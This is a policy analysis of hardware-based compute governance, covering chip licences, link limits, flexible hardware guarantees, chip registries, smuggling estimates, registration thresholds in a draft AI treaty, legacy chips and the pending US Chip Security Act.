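A regulator could also restrict the connections between chips, because chips that exchange data slowly cannot easily share a conventional training run. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, the manufacturer joins chips into a pod, where they exchange data with one another at full speed but can send very little to anything outside. With an adjustable cap, a chip can link to any other chips, up to a limit that only an authorised body such as a regulator can raise.

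In either version, a chip would verify the identity of each new partner before sending it data. It could also encrypt its traffic so that only a device with the right key could read it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take 3% of its computing power. The fixed set is probably simpler to enforce, but a pod's membership would have to change whenever a failed chip was replaced. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 10,000 chips would need to make about 45 such changes a year.

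Ansari describes a proposal, prompted by a BIS request for comment, to keep traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. At that limit, one full exchange of a model the size of Covenant-72B, about 144 gigabytes, would take 144 seconds. Conventional training across pods needs several exchanges a second, so the limit would make it unworkable. But Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates only about every 20 minutes, so 144 seconds would be a modest delay, even without the methods that shrink each exchange.

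A limit that seriously hindered distributed training would therefore have to be much lower, and it would also slow ordinary scientific computing. Ansari found no published analysis of what level would stop frontier training without harming other users. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken link limits and workload reports the most, because a regulator could no longer easily tell how large the cluster was. They think it would weaken licensing less.

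### One licence from issue to renewal

A licence applies to each chip wherever it is, even if the chips working together are in different buildings. Today's H100s do not require a licence. The cycle below combines the format O'Gara and colleagues describe with two other proposals, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) and *Resourced Authority* (2026).

When the hosting firm switches on a licensed chip, its allowance is zero, so it can do no useful work. The chip generates a random number, which the firm sends to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it issues a permit signed with its private key. The permit contains the random number, the chip's identity, a budget and an expiry date. For example, a permit might have a budget of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as an H100 could do in 30 days at top speed, and expire after 40 days.

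The firm loads the permit onto the chip, which verifies the signature without an internet connection, using the authority's public key stored in its permanent memory. A forged permit fails because the forger does not have the private key, and a permit for another chip fails because the identity does not match. An old permit fails because the random number has changed. If the permit passes all these checks, the chip adds the budget to its allowance.

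From then on, the chip subtracts its work from the budget. At top speed it would use up the budget in 30 days. At half speed it would still have a third left on day 40, when the permit expired. The chip needs only a counter to enforce the budget, but to enforce the expiry date it also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back.

Before the permit runs out, the firm sends a new random number and asks for a renewal. If the authority refuses, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed the firm's 1,000 chips would together need nearly 32 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

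Petrie chose expiring permits over a remote "off" command because an owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip. The permit's length is a compromise. If the authority learned on day 2 that the firm had sold its chips illegally, the buyer could keep using them for up to 38 more days. Daily permits would shorten this delay, but an ordinary communications failure could then stop thousands of honest owners' chips. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as a backup.

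*Resourced Authority* emphasises that whoever holds the signing key controls the chips. Someone who stole the key could license any chip, and if every copy were destroyed, the chips could never get another permit. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together. These measures do not settle who the parties should be, or whether other countries would accept hardware that somebody else can disable.

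Under a scheme called Intel On Demand, Intel already sells chips with functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a commercial precedent. It is good evidence that a manufacturer can run a licensing system, but weaker evidence that the system would be secure, because a business customer gains much less by bypassing the licence than a state would gain by unlocking thousands of AI chips.

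A licence also gives the authority no information about the work unless renewal depends on a report. If each of the thirteen hosting firms applied separately and had a clean record, the authority would probably renew all their licences and the shared run would continue.

### Flexible guarantees and embedded off-switches

The most ambitious proposal combines all four features in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, sign reports and, if the rules required it, block a computation. Other parties could then confirm, for example, that training a model took less than 10^26 FLOP,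 without seeing the code or the exact figure.

The design is flexible because authorised parties could update the rules after the chips were in use. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of them had signed it, for example three governments out of five. If sensors detected that someone had opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler case that shows evidence of tampering would be enough where inspectors can visit.

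David Dalrymple, one of the four authors, originally imagined a device that enforced its rules without sending any information to an authority. Nobody would need to know who owned it. The four concluded that this was not feasible, at least at first, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and nobody could justify fully trusting a device without long experience of using it. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. Flexible guarantees would therefore supplement a chip registry rather than replace it.

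Engineers have built some of the parts, but the complete design had not been built as of the 2025 reports. One prototype measures a chip's power use at high resolution. Open-source designs exist for the kind of security processor that could serve as a guarantee processor, and IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responding devices with the highest US security rating. Those devices protect cryptographic processors, however, and an AI chip is much harder to seal because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

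Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. The estimate covers only frontier development, and older chips would still work for other uses. Replacing components such as network cards in existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could probably separate an added part from the chip more easily.

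Petrie's embedded off-switches would put thousands of separate security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would control a small but essential part of the chip's work and need its own permit. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weak point. Petrie estimates that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

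Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per circuit leaves little room for protection against attackers who measure or disturb the electronics. Nobody has published a working chip that could settle the question.

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested this only in simulation, by restricting parts of an Nvidia A100's memory system. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance on typical AI tasks by up to 80%, and the restrictions needed very little extra circuitry. They designed the method mainly to restrain a dangerous AI system while people investigated, but it could also slow a chip whose licence had expired.

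### What works now and what needs research

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, based on published evidence, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions.

| Rating | Ways to measure or limit a chip's work | Other ways to oversee computing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Recognising AI training in cooperative clouds; rough power readings | Cloud billing records; inspections; export controls; reports of large training runs |
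| Needs engineering, no basic research | Attestation with existing commercial security features; limits on cluster size set outside the chip | KYC checks; chip registries; location checks by software |
| Needs research | On-chip meters; workload reports that a determined owner cannot fake; flexible guarantees; off-switches; licences enforced by hardware | Verifiable records of a training run |
| Speculative | On-chip link limits | Large runs that start only when several parties sign |

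The mechanisms that work now mostly rely on a cooperative company or a visiting inspector. Nearly everything that would let a regulator trust a chip held by a hostile owner still needs research.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sounded more optimistic in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It found that leading chips already had much of the required functionality and that closing the remaining gaps would probably take only moderate effort. But like Ansari, CNAS warned that commercial versions of these features were not built to resist a well-resourced attacker with the chip in hand. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this, and Ansari cites a further four years for the improved chips to spread widely enough. The total, five and a half to eight years, is close to Petrie and Aarne's range.

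In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* recommended using country-level location checks immediately but doing more research on higher-stakes features, because a rushed design could force a choice between security and usability. This order still seems sensible, since a failed location check produces a false alarm or misses a smuggled chip, while a faulty off-switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers along with the intended target.

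### Adding up a run across many owners

Even if all thirteen hosting firms had perfect meters, the readings would be the same whether the firms had shared one training run or served thirteen unrelated customers. To detect a shared run, a regulator would need to know which computations fed into which others.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to track this with guarantee processors. A simple running total would not work because it would count some operations twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

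Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a separate figure for every chip whose work had contributed to its data, and attach this list to any data it sent. The receiving processor would add new chips to its own list and keep the higher figure for any chip already on it. In the example, the first chip's list would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

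With this system, the thirteen firms would exchange the lists along with the model updates. The finished model's signed certificate would show about 10^26 FLOP, even if a regulator checked it at a firm whose own chips had done only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

This works only if every chip in the run has a guarantee processor. Updates from an ordinary chip would arrive without a list, so their origin would be unknown. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where large amounts of outside data came from, or that the guarantee processor could delay the data. If the system stopped each run at 10^26 FLOP and held its results for three months before another run could use them, ten successive runs totaling 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

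For runs at several sites at once, they think a delay of a few seconds might be enough. That is plausible when sites exchange data several times a second, but a few seconds would barely slow a run with intervals between exchanges as long as Covenant-72B's. A delay long enough to slow such a run would also hold up honest users loading their own data.

With ordinary meters, regulators could still add up each customer's totals across the firms, as with cloud providers. They would need the right to see all thirteen sets of records, and a customer using several company names could still go unnoticed.

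An owner could also use signed reports to show that its chips had not contributed to a forbidden run, a method Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. The hosting firm's 1,000 chips can do at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. If reports on permitted work covered 7 × 10^24 and signed records of idle time covered another 0.5 × 10^24, the firm would have 0.3 × 10^24 left to explain. However, a developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them afterwards. Because the models exchange little data during training, even linked guarantee processors would record several modest runs. Petrie and colleagues expect a system built this way to perform worse than one large model, and suggest that regulators look for groups of similar simultaneous runs.

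### Small clusters and consumer cards

Few of these features would be built into privately owned graphics cards. CNAS wanted on-chip controls mainly for data-centre chips, with some limited features on consumer cards if export controls were extended to those cards. But most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B used consumer cards. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to want some control over this, since buyers can use cheaper gaming cards in place of data-centre chips.

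Petrie and colleagues would instead protect small users by letting a chip run without a licence if its guarantee processor confirmed that the chip belonged to a small cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside. A university could then keep working even if the authority refused to renew its licence. The connection speed limit is hard to choose, because one that kept exempt clusters out of runs like Covenant-72B might also make large datasets slow to load.

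In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but they do not expect this to prevent control of the most powerful models, which they consider the main danger to international security. That position is reasonable while dangerous capabilities require frontier-scale computing, but it weakens as better algorithms bring those capabilities within reach of a few hundred ordinary chips.

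## Covering small, private and older holdings of chips

If a few hundred ordinary chips could train a dangerous model, a tracking scheme would have to cover universities, small firms, dealers and perhaps private individuals. The largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips and would be the easiest to register. Smaller owners are far more numerous, and some hold smuggled chips. A regulator would have to decide how small a holding to cover and what to do about chips that people already own.

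### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in TPUs it designs itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total.

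These five companies would need few new procedures. They keep inventories, and their sites are so large that an auditor could check many chips in one trip. A public tracker, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, already covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at only 86 sites. But a regulator would learn little from a register of owners about who trains models. At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of their computing power, so nearly all of the chips they use would appear under other companies' names.

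About 24% remains after subtracting the five companies' 71% and the Chinese 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, so this remainder is at least 3.6 million, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in under eight hours at top speed. Some of it belongs to well-known firms such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists much of the rest only as "Other" because public records do not show who owns those chips.

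### Smaller firms, universities and dealers

It can be hard to say who holds a smaller cloud firm's chips. Epoch AI notes that a data-centre developer or outside investors may own chips jointly with the company that uses them, and that a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan. If a registry recorded only the legal owner, inspectors might go to an investment fund with no chips on its premises. The registry would also need to record who runs the site, which would add one line to the form for the hypothetical hosting firm with 1,000 H100-equivalents.

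A university's chips may be spread over several departments, each with its own grants and suppliers. One office could file for all of them, but it would need to know what each department had bought, and purchase records don't always show this. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were included in much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Those buyers were evading export controls, but an honest university's records can also fail to show its chips if a contract lists only "one computing system". To identify the chips, sellers would have to report each one's serial number separately.

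Remote checks do not work on the boxed chips that dealers hold, so a regulator would depend on stock lists and occasional counts. Even dealers with little stock matter, because each sale can leave the regulator not knowing who holds the chip. Sellers in China's grey market told reporters in 2024 of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sold dozens of chips a month. A registry that exempted small sales would miss much of that trade.

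### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At top speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days.

The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of known dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses. The assumed detection rate, with a median of 25%, draws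 on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's, though the ranges overlap. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes more of the chips were recent, faster models.

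Counting chips has been hard even at a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000, as Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 possibly missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. A list of serial numbers checked by an outside body would have settled the question much sooner.

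Investigators can also look for totals that don't match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred. Checks like these can find large diversions, but C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total, which would be too little to notice in national trade statistics.

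Smuggled chips also create a conflict between the two purposes of tracking, because a regulator overseeing AI wants every holder to come forward, however the chips arrived, while one enforcing export controls wants to find the supplier and punish the sale. Reselling these chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese owner could declare them without admitting an offence there, but the declaration could expose the supplier abroad. Any international registry would probably have to limit how export investigators could use its entries, or holders of smuggled chips would not register.

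### Chips designed outside the United States

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications. The designer, the buyers and most of the chips are in China, so BIS has no American sales records to consult. Huawei would also have to supply the public keys before anyone abroad could verify a chip's identity.

Huawei's chips leave only a modest gap in coverage so far. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Outside observers can therefore assess the largest Chinese sites without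 anyone's cooperation, but they could not find a Huawei cluster of 100 chips that way. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A registry without Beijing's participation would have to leave tracking most of that compute to intelligence agencies.

### Where to draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Peter Barnett and a fourth colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the most detailed answer to how small a holding the rules should cover. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce this, any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared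 facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so at full use 16 of them yield

16 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

That is about as much as volunteers supplied to train Covenant-72B. An owner just under the line could reach the treaty's lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think training on that scale is probably acceptable, since models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

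The same reasoning gives a registration cutoff for any training threshold. One chip performs about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, so dividing the threshold by that number gives the largest holding that would need at least two years to reach it. The cutoff is 16 chips for 10^24 FLOP, about 160 for the EU's 10^25 and about 1,600 for California's 10^26. The hosting firm with 1,000 chips would have to register under the EU's threshold but not under California's. These cutoffs assume that each owner works alone, and the thirteen firms that shared one run in the earlier example would all have stayed below California's.

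The draft treaty deals with cooperation partly through its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over any network. The last condition forbids a hidden network of small sites but does little to help inspectors find one. Scher and colleagues therefore set a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The memory on a site's chips limits the size of the model that the site can help train. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a hidden network and force it to use five times as many sites, which would make it easier to notice.

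The memory limit also covers some owners who are within the speed limit. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers is exactly at the speed limit, which is allowed, but its 2,256 gigabytes of memory are well over the memory limit. Newer chips tend to have more memory, so a fixed memory limit will cover more small owners over time.

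Nobody has counted how many people own small groups of AI chips. To give a sense of scale, the table shows how many owners there would be if 1% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 150,000, were split into equal holdings of each size listed.

| Size of holding (H100-equivalents) | Cost at 2025 prices | FLOP a year at full use | Number of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^25 | 150 |
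| 100 | $3.1 million | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 9,400 |
| 8 | $250,000 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 18,800 |
| 1 | $31,000 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 150,000 |

Halving the threshold doubles the number of owners for the same amount of computing power, and inspectors must travel more as the number of addresses grows. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because lower ones become infeasible, though they accept that the treaty might one day need a threshold of 8.

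Algorithmic progress would push the threshold down much further than that. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep the same protection, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 1 after two and a half. This is why their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which they say would normally be a bad idea. Most governments would probably reject such restrictions, and any threshold would then protect them for only a few years.

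A regulator could have the registry record every sale of a data-centre chip, even a single one, but require inspections, location checks and advance notice of transfers only for larger holdings, perhaps from 100 or 160 chips. If the regulator later had to lower that threshold, it would already know whom to contact.

### Gaming cards

Epoch AI's figure of 15 million for the existing stock counts only dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out consumer graphics cards. The draft treaty includes any hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI, and it measures only combined speed and memory. By that measure, the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, is about a third of an H100. One gamer's computer is far below the treaty's threshold, but 48 such cards in one place would reach it. They would have cost under $80,000 at launch, far less than the $500,000 that is supposed to keep ordinary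 people below the threshold.

An internet café or animation studio with 50 of these machines in one building could therefore be running a covered cluster without ever having trained a model. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, and the treaty's technical body could exempt such businesses. Exempting all gaming cards would be riskier, because Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer cards and was large enough to need approval under the treaty, although most of its machines were probably far below the covered-cluster threshold on their own.

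Registering every gaming card sold would involve millions of buyers, most of whom use the cards to play games. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters forming. For consumer cards, that would mostly mean asking retailers and distributors to report bulk orders. Such reports would reveal a warehouse full of cards but not a network of hundreds of volunteers who each own one or two. The realistic way to find such a network would be through its efforts to recruit members.

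### Chips already sold

Most proposals for on-chip features and many for registries would start with new chips. Supporters can point out that the stock of chips grows so fast that old ones soon become a small part of it. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and no chips are retired, a rule that covers only chips sold after it starts misses a share of 1 ÷ g^t after t years.

Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

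| Yearly growth of the stock | Share missed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6× | 38% | 15% | 6% |

If the rule had started when the stock was 15 million H100-equivalents, 15 million would remain uncovered in every column. The share falls only because new chips arrive. If a regulator registered all but 1% of those old chips, and the owners of the missing 150,000 H100-equivalents used them 30% of the time, they would yield

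150,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

That is enough for fourteen runs of 10^26 FLOP, if the holders could combine their chips. The stock is also larger now. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million by early 2026. Growth of 2.6 times a year would bring that to around 40 million by the end of the year. One per cent of that, used at the same rate, would yield about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

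Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, therefore worry more about the number of unmonitored chips than about their share. There is still some reason to ignore old chips when the concern is the newest models, because the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A hidden stock of 150,000 H100-equivalents would have exceeded the record of 100,000 set in September 2024, but it falls further behind the largest data centres every month. However, old chips become more useful over time for training models of a fixed capability. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, the same chips could train 27 to 216 times as many models of today's capability three years from now. Governments that worry about a particular dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, should therefore care more about old chips as time passes.

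The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to locate and declare every group of chips above the threshold, and then require an updated list every 90 days. Domestic authorities would demand reports from owners, go through distributors' sales records and interview people who build data centres. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declare within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following thirty days. Staging could let inspectors take on the work gradually, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide its smaller sites longer to do it.

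### Why a fallback needs years of preparation

Old chips could be added to a registry fairly soon, and could probably be given a basic location check, but secure meters and licences would take much longer. Using CNAS's estimates, Scher and colleagues expect meters and licences to take two to five years to develop for use against a capable state that fears getting caught. New chips with these features might then take another four years to spread. Governments could cut those four years to one or two by adding the features to existing chips, but only if they already knew where those chips were.

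If work started in December 2026, the first route would finish between late 2032 and late 2035, and the second between late 2029 and late 2033. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since CNAS's report the year before. Development also has to start before cluster reporting visibly fails, because a government that ordered secure meters only after noticing a hidden training run in 2028 would wait most of the following decade for them.

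Delay also increases the number of chips the government would eventually have to deal with. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a rule that took effect at the end of 2026 would miss about 40 million H100-equivalents, and one that took effect a year later would miss about 100 million. Both figures include every chip sold without a record before the rule took effect, whoever bought it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips and tracking the supply chain among the tasks that governments have to begin early, along with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It suggests that engineers could design and test one version of those guarantees in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A government might reasonably hesitate to require hardware features for a danger that may never arrive, especially since a badly chosen feature would stay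 in service for years. That is a good reason to develop and test the secure features now without yet requiring them, but a weak reason not to record sales, which costs little and can stop at any time.

### What to do about old chips

Regulators have four main ways to reduce the number of legacy chips, meaning those sold before a tracking rule took effect. The table compares them for 150,000 H100-equivalents. The resale row is based on the assumption that a tenth of legacy chips change hands each year.

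| Remedy | Rough cost | Speed | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-back | Up to $4.7 billion at 2025 prices for new chips | Fast once funded | Owners who prefer secrecy to money |
| Voluntary co-location in monitored data centres | About 225 megawatts of data-centre capacity, plus moving the chips | As fast as space becomes available | Owners who refuse or need their chips on site |
| Registration at resale | Paperwork for each sale | 27% of chips after three years, 65% after ten | Owners who never sell or who sell in secret |
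| Waiting for wear-out | Almost nothing | Many years | Every owner until then |

A buy-back is the simplest remedy and the most expensive. Second-hand chips should cost less than new ones, though a government would have to at least match other buyers' offers. Buying all 15 million chips would cost about $470 billion, while buying 1% of them would cost little compared with the industry's yearly investment, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. A government could recover part of the money by renting the chips out from a monitored data centre. Most sellers would presumably buy newer chips, which would be in the registry. A US government buy-back would not cover the chips that smugglers have taken to China.

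Forcing owners to give up their chips would not save much money, at least in the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take chips for a public purpose under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay owners fair compensation.

With co-location, the owner keeps the chips but moves them into a monitored data centre and uses them remotely. At Colossus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts a chip, 16 chips need 24 kilowatts, which costs about $21,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner would be paying most of that anyway. Scher and colleagues do not consider the arrangement very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. That seems right for a start-up, but less so for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises or a laboratory that needs its chips beside its robots.

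Scher and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme could reassure rival powers, since each would suspect the other of holding chips back. A scheme within one country can be held to a lower standard. Each university that moves its chips leaves inspectors one fewer site to visit, and subsidised rack space might persuade many universities to do so.

Registration at resale costs the least of the active remedies, and it can start without a search for chips. It works slowly, and honest traders would register long before anyone with something to hide. It would work better if lawful buyers refused unregistered chips, because owners who didn't register would then lose money. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of all sales but left it out of their draft, since they expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. That expectation looks optimistic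 given how widely estimates of smuggled chips vary.

Waiting for older chips to wear out works badly because AI chips rarely fail. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of 150,000 would still have about 143,000 working chips after ten years. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and how long they keep them is disputed. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

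If the large cloud companies sold their retired but working chips second-hand, computing power would move from the owners a regulator can most easily watch to those it can least easily find. The draft treaty would prevent this by treating every retired chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Governments could adopt a similar rule for large owners without a treaty. Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, so requiring them to report or destroy the chips they retire would cover most of those that might otherwise be sold to scattered buyers over the next few years.

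## Laws, company programmes and enforcement budgets so far

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the pending law that comes closest to creating a chip registry. It would let the US Commerce Department keep a record of where exported AI chips are and who uses them, and it would require a way of checking that those chips have not reached a forbidden country. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed it, although leaders of both chambers had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will require location checks from some of its foreign customers. Both efforts would build parts that a fallback needs, but only for chips abroad.

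### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a detailed recent proposal. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it in June as an addition to the House defence bill. The final wording may differ.

The amendment takes its list of chips from existing export controls, in which BIS gives each controlled product a code. The main codes are 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes gaming cards, so the Act would not have covered most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B.

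Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports to another country or transfers to a new user within a foreign country. The mechanism would not have to be in the chip itself.

| Permitted method | What happens | Who vouches for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit or inventory | Someone counts the chips at their approved destination | The auditor |
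| Company certification | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable confirms that all its chips are accounted for | The company itself |
| Signal check | A landmark server times the chip's reply, using secure software or firmware | Whoever runs the server |
| Other methods | Anything that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

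Commerce could set different methods for different regions and companies. It might accept certification for an American cloud company's own data centre in Ireland but require signal checks for a reseller's customers in Malaysia. To use certification, an American company would have to satisfy Commerce that it continuously controls the operation, repair and disposal of its chips. The amendment calls the company's statement that it does so an "attestation", though this is not a cryptographic signature from a chip.

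CSET's comparison found only physical inspections and signal delay satisfactory on all its criteria, so a rule that relied heavily on certification would be weaker than one that relied on those two. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, rightly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or their dates to be secret. An owner who knows the date can prepare. Commerce could fix this in its own rule, since an unannounced audit can still be periodic.

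The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip working outside a set area) or any physical change to the hardware. It does not ban such requirements either, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. But a government that wanted to require meters or licences on chips would need some other legal basis.

An earlier, marked-up draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, contains wording that would have had Commerce study ways to verify a chip's workload and to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 amendment mentions neither, though Commerce could still choose to study them under a general heading for other methods.

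### Reporting a missing chip

The July 2025 draft would have required anyone with an export licence to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 amendment, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, with a different trigger. Companies would report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

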